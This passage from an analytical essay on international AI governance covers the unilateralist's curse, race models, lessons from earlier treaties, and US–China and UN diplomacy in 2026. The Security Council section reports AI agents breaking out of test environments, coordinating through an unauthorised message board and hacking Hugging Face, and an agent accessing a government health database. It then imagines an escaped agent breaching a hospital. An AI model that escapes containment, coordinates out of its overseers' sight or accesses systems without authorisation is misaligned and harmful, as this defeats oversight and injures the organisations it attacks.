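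In this example, disagreement can ruin voluntary cooperation without ruling out a binding agreement. This is consistent with the argument for agreeing on measures without agreeing on the reasons for them, provided the measures include verification and some penalty for cheating.

### When one optimist is enough

In the chip game, safety requires many people to contribute, but with AI a single actor may be enough to cause harm, for example by publishing a dangerous model that nobody can recall. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that when any one member of a group can take an action that affects everybody, even well-meaning members will take it too often if each relies on their own judgement.

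Suppose an action has a true value of −1, so it does more harm than good. Each actor estimates this value with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1, and acts if the estimate is above zero. A single actor wrongly acts about 16% of the time. The chance that all of *N* independent actors hold back is about 0.84<sup>*N*</sup>, so the chance that at least one acts is about 1 − 0.84<sup>*N*</sup>.

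| Independent actors | Chance that at least one acts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |

The most optimistic actor decides for the rest, even though no actor here is selfish or biased towards acting. The more actors there are, the more optimistic that one is likely to be. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, one of many people who could have imported rabbits into Australia. Only one person had to decide to do it, and in 1859 Austin imported a dozen or two, reportedly expecting that they "could do little harm".

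The calculation assumes that the errors are independent and that the action has the same value whoever takes it. But AI developers read the same research, so their errors are partly shared, which weakens the curse. They also profit from their own releases, so some may release a system even when they correctly judge that doing so will make the world worse off.

Sharing evidence is the first of three remedies that Bostrom and colleagues propose. If the ten actors averaged their estimates and acted on the result, the chance of a mistake would fall from 82% to less than 0.1%. This is a stronger argument for a shared risk assessment than anything in the threshold experiments. But averaging works this well only if the actors' errors are independent, so that they cancel out. If all ten relied on the same faulty test, the chance of a mistake would be 16%, the same as for a single actor, and all ten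 would make it together. Bostrom and colleagues add that people often still disagree after sharing everything, and that some information is too dangerous to share.

The second remedy is for each actor to be more cautious than their own estimate suggests. An actor about to go ahead alone can reason that everyone else who had the choice decided against it, and probably had reason to. The actors don't need to communicate, but each needs unusual modesty and a rough idea of how many others face the same choice.

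Actors can also keep their opinions but let the group decide, which Bostrom and colleagues describe as "comply in action, defy in thought". If five actors held a majority vote, the chance of approving the harmful action would fall from 58% to about 3%. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The suspension lasted until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines.

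This is harder among states. If every developer obeys its own government, the most permissive government decides for the world, as it could with Dong's rival "governance laboratories". A vote would help, but someone has to decide who can vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if only those able to act may vote, the result can favour action, because some who thought acting unwise will never have developed the ability to do it. Most countries can't build frontier AI, so they would have no vote under such a rule, even though the AI would affect them.

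Requiring everyone's consent creates the opposite problem. If a measure has a true value of +1 and any of ten governments can block it, the same calculation gives an 82% chance that at least one will block it by mistake. A forum that works by consensus may therefore reject good measures even when every member means well. As examples of this power to block, Bostrom and colleagues mention the UN Security Council veto and treaties that every signatory must ratify.

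Bostrom and colleagues also consider the objection that mavericks have often been right. One example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures, and that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons. The objection is strongest as a case against secrecy and weakest as a case for allowing irreversible actions. A government could protect whistleblowers and still forbid companies to publish certain models on their own judgement.

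### When information makes a race worse

Sharing evidence about danger can also reveal who is ahead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states competing to build a powerful military technology. Each state decides how much to invest in safety, and investing more slows its progress. The winner uses the technology, and the less it has invested in safety, the more likely it is to cause a disaster that harms both states.

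Emery-Xu and colleagues compared three situations: neither state knows how capable either of them is, each knows only its own capability, or both know both capabilities. The first is always at least as safe as the second, because a state that doesn't know whether it is ahead can't tell whether cutting corners on safety would help it.

Full information has two opposing effects. States that discover a wide gap between them compete less, because the leader can be careful and still expect to win, while the laggard has little hope of catching up. But if they discover they are nearly level, they cut back on safety to get ahead. The second effect outweighs the first when even a small lead is likely to decide the race and the states badly want to avoid losing to each other.

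In the extreme case where the slightest lead guarantees victory, the leader's chance of using the technology safely equals its lead divided by a measure of enmity, capped at 100%. If enmity is 0.9, a lead of 0.9 makes the technology completely safe, a lead of 0.45 leaves a 50% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.09 leaves a 90% chance. These numbers show why it might be unwise to publish a ranking of developers who are almost level, though they aren't forecasts.

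Secrecy can also be dangerous. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States quickly built its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had only four. Emery-Xu and colleagues use this history to illustrate their model rather than to test it. The model suggests that accurate information would have helped in this case, because the real gap was large and the United States was ahead.

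Good news about safety may also help less than people hope. In the *Safety Not Guaranteed* model, states can respond to a safer technology by taking more risks with it, which offsets some of the benefit. An assessment that reported progress in controlling AI might likewise lead two close rivals to take more risks.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a race between two companies in which disaster strikes, in effect, when the leading technology crosses an unknown threshold. Each company advances at the same speed until it decides to stop for good. The race ends if each company immediately sees when the other stops and the danger eventually outweighs the profit from going further, because a company that stops knows that its rival will notice and then prefer to stop too. Uncertainty about the threshold is therefore less damaging here than in the chip game, where players had to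 commit before they could see what the others did.

This result depends on quick detection and on trust. If a company takes too long to learn that its rival has stopped, both may race until disaster occurs. The same can happen if each suspects that the other is a "crazy type" that will never stop. When trust is low, both always keep racing. At intermediate levels, they may either stop at once or never stop. When trust is high, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever.

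More transparency can at first make things worse at these intermediate levels. When companies detect each other's decisions faster, each loses less by waiting for the other to stop first, so neither stops immediately. Stopping immediately becomes the best choice again only when detection is faster still. A weak inspection regime could therefore be worse than none for rivals who partly trust each other, although this result comes from one simplified model.

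Fudenberg and Koh assume that both companies know how the danger grows. But a government that believed there was no danger would behave much like their "crazy type", since it would never see a reason to stop. As in the earlier coordination game, a joint statement on the risk could reduce a rival's suspicion even without locating the threshold, but it would have to be more convincing than a pledge in the chip game.

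### From students to states

The players in these experiments were anonymous, had equal resources and didn't answer to voters or companies. The United States and China know each other well, negotiate for years and can punish each other through trade. These differences could make cooperation easier or harder. Repetition seems to help somewhat. Groups facing a very uncertain threshold had a 42% chance of avoiding catastrophe in the ten-round game, compared with almost no chance in the single-round game.

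The size of the effects is therefore a poor guide to how states would behave. Hurlstone and colleagues warn that their tokens don't translate readily into real climate policy, and the translation to AI would be harder still because there is no agreed quantity to measure. The results don't show that governments must locate AI's danger point to within 10%.

Large uncertainty about the threshold undermined cooperation among German students, people at an Australian university and an online sample aged 18 to 79. The online groups still coped well when safety cost little.

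In another experiment, reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants' choices between safe and unsafe development depended on their position in the race and on what their rivals had done. Once the researchers accounted for these factors, participants' general attitude to risk didn't significantly predict their choices. If officials behave similarly, replacing a reckless minister with a cautious one may change a state's choices less than slowing a rival down would.

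Students may be a poor guide to how officials respond to evidence, however. In *COP21 climate negotiators’ responses to climate model forecasts*, researchers asked people involved in the 2015 Paris climate talks to estimate future warming, showed them the forecasts of climate models and asked again. The negotiators gave the forecasts less weight than their own earlier beliefs, and changed their estimates less than a comparison group of business students. They changed them more when they saw the individual models' estimates as well as the overall range. Negotiators may not accept the odds in a scientific report, even one their own governments commissioned, as readily as the players in the chip game accepted the odds on the instruction sheet.

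## What earlier treaties show about scientific agreement

Real negotiators have often known less than the players in the chip game but have sometimes done better. Their record helps test Pouget and colleagues' claim that progress requires shared scientific understanding. If the claim is true, states should not have signed strong treaties while the science was still in doubt. The ozone treaty is nearly a counterexample, although people usually cite it as a triumph of science.

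### Ozone: the treaty before the proof

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, reach the upper atmosphere intact. There they break apart and release chlorine, which destroys ozone.

The dates don't quite fit the usual account of the ozone hole, in which scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica and explained it, and governments then agreed to act. *Discovering the Cause of the Ozone Hole*, a history by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), follows that order.

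| Date | Science | Diplomacy |
|---|---|---|
| March 1985 | Theory and computer models, but no proven loss | Vienna Convention: cooperation on research, with no limits on any chemical |
| May 1985 | British scientists report the ozone hole | |
| August–September 1987 | Research aircraft fly into the hole to find its cause | Montreal Protocol, signed on 16 September: halve the use of five CFCs by 1998 and freeze three related chemicals, the halons |
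| March 1988 | An international panel blames mainly man-made chlorine | |
| June 1990 | | London amendment: phase the CFCs out completely |

Richard Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, told the US Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people in rich countries live. The models' predictions changed each time scientists refined them. Most scientists considered the Antarctic ozone hole an anomaly, because the models had not predicted it and it might have had natural causes.

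Adrian Tuck, the project scientist for the 1987 flights, writes in *The Airborne Antarctic Ozone Experiment 30 years on* (2017) that the results had an immediate impact on the Montreal meeting, whereas Benedick says that scientists announced even the preliminary results about two weeks after the signing. Some delegates may have heard about the results informally. But the UN Environment Programme's *Draft Synthesis Report* (1989), prepared for the treaty's first review, supports Benedick on the main point. It calls the scientific basis of the Protocol a "theoretical prediction" and lists the cause of the hole among the findings made since.

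States didn't need settled science to agree on the first ozone treaty. Benedick nevertheless calls "an accepted common body of data and analysis" the prerequisite for a political solution. He has in mind reports such as *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, on which about 150 scientists of various nationalities worked for more than a year. That report couldn't prove that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, but it gave every delegation the same account of what researchers knew and didn't know. The ozone case is good evidence that a full shared risk assessment like this one helps, but weaker evidence that one is indispensable, because Benedick took part in the negotiations and nobody can know how they would have gone without the report.

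The European Community had access to the same report and still opposed strong controls. Benedick says that its position relied largely on data from a few chemical companies, and that his team once found an official European instruction drafted on the letterhead of a French producer, Atochem. Robert Reinstein, who negotiated the treaty's trade and control articles for the United States, gives a less flattering account of both sides. In an oral history published by ADST, an American association that records diplomats' memories, he says the dispute resembled a trade negotiation between companies that were ready to sell substitutes for CFCs and companies, such as Britain's ICI, that were not.

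The worst deadlock was over what to limit, and more research on the atmosphere would not have resolved it. The Europeans wanted to cap production. They exported about 40% of what they made, so under a cap they could have kept supplying their own customers by exporting less. The Americans wanted to cap each country's net supply, meaning production plus imports minus exports. Over dinner, Reinstein and a friend from the European Commission worked out that the treaty could cap both. Neither had the authority to suggest this, so they asked a Swedish delegate to propose it.

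### Why the ozone treaty held

The Protocol banned trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out, unless they could show that they were complying anyway. It also threatened to restrict products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and even products made with them, such as electronics. This mattered a great deal to South Korea. OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) notes that Korea could probably soon have made all the CFCs it needed, but it exported electronics worth $13.5 billion in 1989, mainly to the treaty's members. Korea joined in 1992. Reinstein calls the restrictions a signal and says that governments never had to impose them. In 1993, governments dropped the idea of restricting products made with CFCs because detecting the traces would have cost far more than it was worth.

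Threats would not have been enough to bring in the largest developing countries. An Indian diplomat told Benedick early on, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." The Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, but few joined until 1990, when the members agreed to create a fund to pay their additional costs. They set aside $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million for when India and China joined.

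Substitutes also arrived faster and more cheaply than industry had predicted. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, said in 1986 that it could have alternatives on the market within about five years given appropriate incentives, which the treaty then provided. The OECD concludes that nobody can separate the effects of the trade restrictions, the funding and countries' other reasons for joining.

Better science mattered most after the Montreal Protocol was signed. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, more than 100 scientists led by Robert Watson, found that man-made chlorine was primarily responsible for the Antarctic ozone hole and that ozone over much of the northern hemisphere had thinned by 1.7 to 3.0% since 1969. Earlier that month, DuPont's chairman had said that the evidence did not point to a need for dramatic cuts in CFCs. Within days of the panel's report, the company called for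 a total phase-out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* (1988). DuPont expected to sell the substitutes, which made the evidence easier to accept, but its interests had hardly changed in the three weeks between the two statements.

The original 1987 treaty would not have solved the problem. UNEP calculated that even if every country obeyed it, the chlorine in the atmosphere would at least double over the following century. Later research cited by the OECD estimated that skin cancer rates would have quadrupled by 2100 without any treaty and doubled under the 1987 terms, but would peak at about 10% above normal around 2060 under the terms agreed by 1992. Governments agreed on a first step while the theory was unproven, but they probably would not have agreed to abolish the chemicals without the later evidence.

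The negotiators had planned for this. Expert panels review the science, technology and economics at least every four years, and the members can then tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. The new limits bind every member after six months, without new ratification.

Nobody negotiating the Montreal Protocol in 1987 knew where the danger point was, either. Chlorine over Antarctica had tripled with no visible effect, but the ozone collapsed once chlorine passed about two parts per billion. By 1987 it was already well above that level. Judging by the threshold experiments, such uncertainty should have ruined cooperation, but the players in those experiments, unlike the treaty's parties, could not punish anyone who refused to pay.

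The ozone layer is recovering, though the hole varies too much from year to year for a single year to show the trend. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest in over two decades, according to the WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, which NOAA (2026) attributes to unusual weather. Scientists still expect the layer to recover later this century.

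### Climate: better science, weaker promises

Climate diplomacy began with a similar theory and copied some of the same mechanisms. Scientists met in Villach, Austria, in 1980 and 1985 to discuss signs that people were warming the planet. In the summer of 1987, while preparing for Montreal, Benedick recommended that the United States propose an official international body to assess climate science. Some officials who usually opposed environmental rules unexpectedly supported him, hoping that such a body would give governments more control over the science. Governments set up the IPCC the following year.

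In 1992 governments agreed in a framework convention to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, without saying what level was dangerous. By 1995 the IPCC had reported that the balance of evidence suggested a discernible human influence on the climate. Governments therefore had an official finding of human influence when they adopted the Kyoto Protocol in December 1997, whereas the signatories of the Montreal Protocol had only a prediction that people would damage the ozone layer.

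The Kyoto Protocol required industrial countries to cut their combined emissions to about 5% below the 1990 level by 2008–12. Five months before it was adopted, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. The Senate had approved the Montreal Protocol unanimously. The United States never ratified Kyoto, and Canada withdrew in 2011, when its emissions were far above its target. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall, plus 30%, in the next period, but it could avoid this by leaving the treaty or refusing a new target. Barrett thinks Kyoto failed mainly because it had no real means of enforcement.

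In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments aimed to keep warming well below 2°C but let each country choose its own contribution. UNU credits the IPCC's assessments with laying the scientific foundation for the agreement, and nearly 200 governments probably could not have settled on a temperature goal without them. But the agreement does not penalize a country that promises little or breaks its promise, and the United States has left it twice. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 60% higher than in 1990.

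Agreement on the evidence was not enough to cut emissions. It probably helped, since emissions might have risen even more without it. Some governments subsidised solar panels and batteries partly because of the science, which helped to make them cheap. Cutting emissions was also much harder than replacing CFCs. Fossil fuels supplied about four fifths of the world's energy, and in 1997 no company could offer a replacement within five years.

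### Arms control: agreeing on what each side could see

The United States and the Soviet Union reached several nuclear arms agreements while each regarded the other as the main threat to peace. Both knew what a nuclear weapon would do to a city, so they didn't need a scientific panel to establish the danger. Their scientific disputes were about how to detect violations.

In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc experts met in Geneva to assess whether a ban on nuclear tests could be verified. They agreed that a worldwide network of about 170 monitoring stations could detect most explosions. Within months, the United States presented new data showing that small underground tests were harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the experts had thought. The Soviet Union saw this as an attempt to go back on the agreement. By early 1963, the United States wanted at least seven inspections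 a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three.

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, all of which could be detected from outside the testing country's borders. Scientific agreement helped, since both sides knew that fallout from atmospheric tests spread around the world. But scientists had not agreed on how reliably underground tests could be detected from abroad, so the treaty allowed them, and the United States and the Soviet Union went on testing underground for decades.

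The United States and the Soviet Union also disagreed about which weapons were dangerous. American officials argued in the 1960s that defences against missiles would provoke the other side to build more missiles. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, replied in 1967 that a system for preventing an attack could not be a cause of the arms race. Five years later the two countries strictly limited such defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles in a separate agreement. Adler credits American arms control experts with helping to persuade Soviet officials, so beliefs did converge to some extent. But the Soviet Union also had reason to fear losing a race to build expensive defences.

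Both agreements of 1972 relied on spy satellites, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide weapons from them. Negotiators limited launchers instead of warheads partly because satellites can't count warheads. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar station near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. Soviet officials denied the violation until 1989, when they admitted it and agreed to dismantle the station.

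The Biological Weapons Convention, which both countries also signed in 1972, had no inspection system. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme afterwards and employed tens of thousands of people in it. Everyone agreed that plague was dangerous, but this agreement didn't help other countries find the laboratories.

By December 1987 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was willing to accept inspectors. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, signed that month, required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They destroyed 2,692 in under four years, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. But verification can't make a government want a treaty. The United States left the 1972 treaty on missile defences in 2002 and the 1987 treaty in 2019,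 having accused Russia of violating the second.

In these cases, states didn't need to agree on who threatened whom. Agreement on the weapons' effects was so complete that it can't explain why some treaties succeeded and others didn't. Agreement on detection methods came much closer to being necessary. This supports Dong's later view that rivals should start with verification, although the Soviet Union and the United States took almost thirty years after the Geneva meeting to place inspectors at factory gates.

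### Beef: rival committees and a twenty-year quarrel

The European Community banned growth hormones in cattle in the 1980s, and in 1989 extended the ban to imported meat. American farmers used these hormones widely, and American regulators considered them safe. The United States responded with 100% tariffs on some European food.

Science could not settle the dispute because the two sides relied on different assessments. In the late 1980s, a joint expert committee of the UN's food and health agencies had concluded that residues of the hormones were safe if farmers used them properly. The international body that sets food standards adopted limits on that basis in 1995, but only by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions. In 1999, a European scientific committee concluded that one of the hormones, oestradiol, could cause cancer and that researchers knew too little about the others to set a safe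 dose. Bommasani fears the same kind of fragmentation over AI.

World Trade Organization judges ruled in 1998 that the European ban on hormone-treated beef did not rest on a proper risk assessment. The EU kept the ban. Arbitrators then estimated that the ban cost American exporters $116.8 million a year, and allowed the United States to put tariffs on European goods worth the same amount. Much of the cost of the tariffs fell on people who had nothing to do with cattle, including the makers of Roquefort cheese and Dijon mustard.

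In 2009, after twenty years of dispute, the governments stopped trying to persuade each other and agreed on measures without agreeing on the reasons for them. The EU kept its rule but opened a duty-free quota for beef from cattle raised without the hormones, which gave American farmers a market. The United States began to lift its tariffs.

Agreement on the science might not have ended the dispute any sooner. In a similar dispute over genetically modified crops, the evidence did converge. UNU reports that decades of studies found approved crops no riskier to health than conventional ones, after which the debate moved to ethics, economics and governance. European farmers still grow very few modified crops, although the EU imports large amounts of modified soya for animal feed.

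Neither dispute did much harm beyond the lost trade. Disagreement was tolerable because each side bore most of the risk of its own mistake. Europeans paid more for beef if they were wrong about it, and mostly Americans ate the residues if the American position was wrong.

### Four cases and a rule

| Case | Agreement on the science | Agreement on measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | A shared assessment of an unproven theory, then proof after signing | Cuts in 1987 and a full phase-out later, backed by trade restrictions and a fund | The ozone layer is recovering |
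| Climate | Strong, and growing with each report | Binding targets for some countries at Kyoto, voluntary ones at Paris | Emissions are far above the 1990 level |
| US–Soviet arms control | Complete on the weapons' effects, partial on detection | Limits mostly on what each side could check | Large reductions, but several treaties have ended |
| Hormone-treated beef | Rival committees disagreed | None on safety, but a trade deal in 2009 | The ban remains and the tariffs are gone |

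The four cases in this table can't establish a general rule, such as that enforcement matters and science doesn't. They are all famous, and ozone is famous largely because it went well. The table leaves out treaties that nobody tried to negotiate because nobody had noticed the danger, and these might be the best evidence that science matters. The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one difference. Ozone had stronger penalties than climate, but it also had cheaper substitutes and far fewer producers.

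Even a few cases can count against the proposed rule that states need a shared understanding before they can act. If shared understanding means settled science, the Montreal Protocol shows that states can sometimes act without it. If it means only a common statement of what is known and unknown, the Montreal Protocol fits the rule, and the 2009 beef deal is a modest exception.

### What is different about AI

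The earlier negotiators had more time. Thirteen years passed between Molina and Rowland's theory and the Montreal Protocol, and fifteen between the first Villach meeting and the IPCC's finding of a human influence. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, adds that climate scientists have large datasets and complex predictive models, while AI researchers have no widely accepted method of long-term forecasting. The part of the Montreal Protocol most worth copying may therefore be the rule that lets members tighten its limits within six months.

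Private companies also control much more of the evidence about AI than they did about ozone. A scientist could measure CFCs in the open air without asking DuPont. When the British government, which opposed strong controls, stopped funding the Antarctic team that had found the ozone hole, American chemical manufacturers paid instead, because they wanted an answer one way or the other. Outsiders can test a released AI model themselves, but they have to ask the developer about an unreleased one. AI experts have moved into industry too. According to the same essay, over 70% of new AI PhDs went there in 2022, and fewer than 20% stayed in universities.

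AI's military value makes arms control the closer comparison. Military uses complicated even the ozone negotiations, though on a small scale. Both superpowers wanted to keep halons for putting out fires in military aircraft, and the 1987 treaty only froze halons while it halved CFCs. With AI, the systems that governments might want to restrain are often the ones their armed forces want most. These systems are also harder to count than missile silos, since a model can be copied and stored like any other large file.

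Earlier treaties that set limits expressed them in a common unit. The Montreal Protocol gives each chemical a score for how much ozone it can destroy, with the most common CFCs at about 1 and many of their first replacements at 0.11 or less. A country could add up its chemicals, weighted by score, and choose which to give up first. Climate negotiators count tonnes of carbon dioxide, and arms negotiators counted launchers. For AI, governments have tried thresholds based on computing power, which measure the resources used to build a system more than the harm it could cause.

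Trade restrictions would be harder to copy in an AI agreement than they look. They worked on South Korea because the treaty's members bought most of its exports. A similar threat might bring smaller countries into an AI agreement, since few places make advanced chips. But participation by the United States and China matters most, and each is large enough to build its own market.

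## What governments agreed and refused in 2026

Before 2026, the United States and China had held one round of official talks on AI. By early December 2026, they had agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. American officials said that the two presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Larger groups of governments met throughout the year but usually agreed on less.

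| When | Forum | What governments agreed | Written down? | Shared description of the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | UN General Assembly | To appoint a 40-member scientific panel | Yes, by a vote of 117 to 2 | No, since the panel had yet to report |
| February | Summit in New Delhi | Voluntary initiatives | Yes, in a declaration | Only in general terms |
| May | Trump and Xi in Beijing | To start talks on AI | China announced it | No |
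| July | UN Global Dialogue in Geneva | Nothing binding | In a summary by the co-chairs | No |
| 23 September | UN Security Council | Nothing | No | No |
| 23–25 September | Trump and Xi in Washington | A dialogue and an incident channel | In two separate national texts | Only "risks and benefits" |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | Human involvement in military decisions, on the American account | No | Both sides spoke of human involvement or control, in different senses |
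| 30 November | Britain's Manchester Compact | Nothing yet | Only as a proposal | Not yet |

### A vote and a declaration

In the General Assembly's February vote, only the United States and Paraguay opposed the appointment of the panel's members, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. American diplomats said that the panel exceeded the UN's mandate, and that they would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. This was a strong reaction to a panel that makes no policy recommendations. The panel also had no findings yet, so the Americans were objecting to who would describe the danger, which is the kind of contest Dong writes about.

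About a week later, more than 80 governments, including those of the United States and China, endorsed a declaration at the New Delhi summit. It called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI and relied on voluntary initiatives. At the same summit, Michael Kratsios said that the Trump administration totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States could take both positions because the declaration committed no government to anything, so the US endorsement is little evidence of how it saw the risks.

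### Two rivals agree to talk

In an interview in Beijing in May 2026, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that the "two AI superpowers" would begin talks and agree on ways to keep the most advanced models away from non-state actors, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* China announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but the United States had issued no similar statement when CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. The paper called the summit's discussion of AI and chips surprisingly muted.

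Bessent had chosen a danger that both governments could easily agree on, since neither had caused it. Cyberattacks by the two states were more awkward to discuss. Trump told reporters that he had raised cybersecurity with Xi, and that Xi had talked about American attacks.

The only earlier round of official talks, in Geneva in May 2024, had gone badly. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), this was because the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. An agreed agenda might have prevented this mismatch, but a joint scientific report probably would not have, because the delegations disagreed about priorities more than facts.

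Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists questions that such an agenda would have to settle, including who attends, how to treat open models and whether to discuss chip controls. Carnegie wants the United States to refuse any deal that trades chips for Chinese safety commitments. Refusing would keep the talks on safety but remove the main thing China wanted from them in 2024.

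Unofficial talks had continued in the meantime. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, where Dong works, has held 14 rounds with the Brookings Institution since October 2019. Haas's theory suggests that meetings like these help governments work out what they want. They may have done so here, but because they had been going on for more than six years, they can't explain why the governments agreed to talk in May 2026 rather than earlier.

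### Geneva and the rival clubs

All 193 UN members could attend the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July, and 170 countries did, according to *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026). Finlay, who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI, wrote the article with Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science minister. They think the countries found some common ground on mechanisms for governing AI, but they complain that the scientists who study the risks and the diplomats who negotiate about them work separately, with no structured way to talk to one another. If they are right, the UN has set up a panel to inform its members but no formal way to bring the panel's findings into their negotiations.

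In *The Internet Had a North Star*, Komaitis (2026) is more critical, arguing that governments in Geneva agreed that AI needs governing but disagreed completely on what governing it should achieve. He contrasts this with the early internet, when democracies and autocracies quarrelled over censorship and surveillance but agreed that networks should be able to connect, an aim engineers could write standards for.

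The comparison with the internet partly undermines his argument. Governments could support the technical aim of connecting networks while disagreeing about nearly everything the internet was for. AI may not need a grander purpose either, but a useful technical aim is harder to find when governments worry mainly about what the technology might do.

Smaller groups of governments achieved more that summer, mostly where their members already agreed. In June the G7 leaders called for AI systems to suit the age of their users, for example by adapting a chatbot's language for children, and for coordinated measures against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. But Tanner and colleagues note that the leaders did not mention the Hiroshima Process, the G7's own reporting scheme for developers of advanced AI, in their texts.

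Later that month, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and hopes to host in Shanghai. So far the two groups have competed for members more than they have tested different rules, so they are only a little like Dong's competing laboratories.

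### The Security Council hears about runaway agents

AI came up in 128 of 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's annual debate in September, compared with five statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 23 September France, which held the Security Council's presidency, convened the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI.

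The delegates had recent incidents to discuss. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked the Hugging Face platform. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

France argued that AI makes cyber, biological and chemical expertise more accessible, including to people who would misuse it. That would bring AI within the Council's responsibilities. Kratsios replied that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and China took the opposite position. The meeting was a briefing, so the Council had no text to vote on.

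Most of the detailed proposals came from a scientist and company heads rather than governments. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted common testing standards, a system for notifying others of serious incidents, and ways for states to assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments.

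The ban would be the easiest of these to sign, partly because it would add little. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its members to develop such weapons by any method, and the Soviet Union was able to cheat because the convention has no inspections. Screening orders for synthetic DNA might be more useful, and a contributor to ChinaFile suggests it as a possible first agreement between the United States and China. Companies would have to change what they do, and officials could check whether they had.

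Yoshua Bengio called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Sam Altman of OpenAI also wanted incidents reported and classified. Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face had been the victim in July, wanted developers to share complete records of what their agents did. But he disagreed with Bengio about how to describe the danger, and warned against fear-based narratives and science-fiction imagery. He thought the biggest risk was that only a few companies and countries would have powerful AI. Their agreement on reporting is a small example of people supporting similar measures for different reasons, though none represented a government.

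### One channel, two names

Two days later, the White House announced a dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents. The governments never published a joint text, but they described the arrangement in almost the same words:

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
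| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The official Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), does not include this and uses "AI" throughout. The disagreement over the name did not harm the channel, but it shows that American and Chinese reports of what both leaders agreed may differ, even on something as simple as a name.

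Neither text defines an incident. It is also unclear what kind of notice each side would give the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). At talks before the summit, the United States had proposed an alert system for incidents that count as threats to national security. This system would be narrower than what Bengio wanted, and probably too narrow to cover the attack on Hugging Face.

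An American company's agent might escape from a test and break into a Chinese hospital's computers. If Washington reports it, Beijing learns that the intruder was American and may suspect espionage, but Beijing will be more suspicious if Washington says nothing and it traces the attack itself. The channel helps only if officials report quickly and the other side believes them. Beijing would have reason to doubt a report, because a government that had attacked on purpose could also call it an accident. Records that an outsider could check, such as those Dong and Delangue want, would make a warning more credible.

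The channel was apparently still unfinished in November. Bessent said in a speech that the countries were establishing it so that each could promptly warn the other about serious incidents, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

### What the presidents said in Shenzhen

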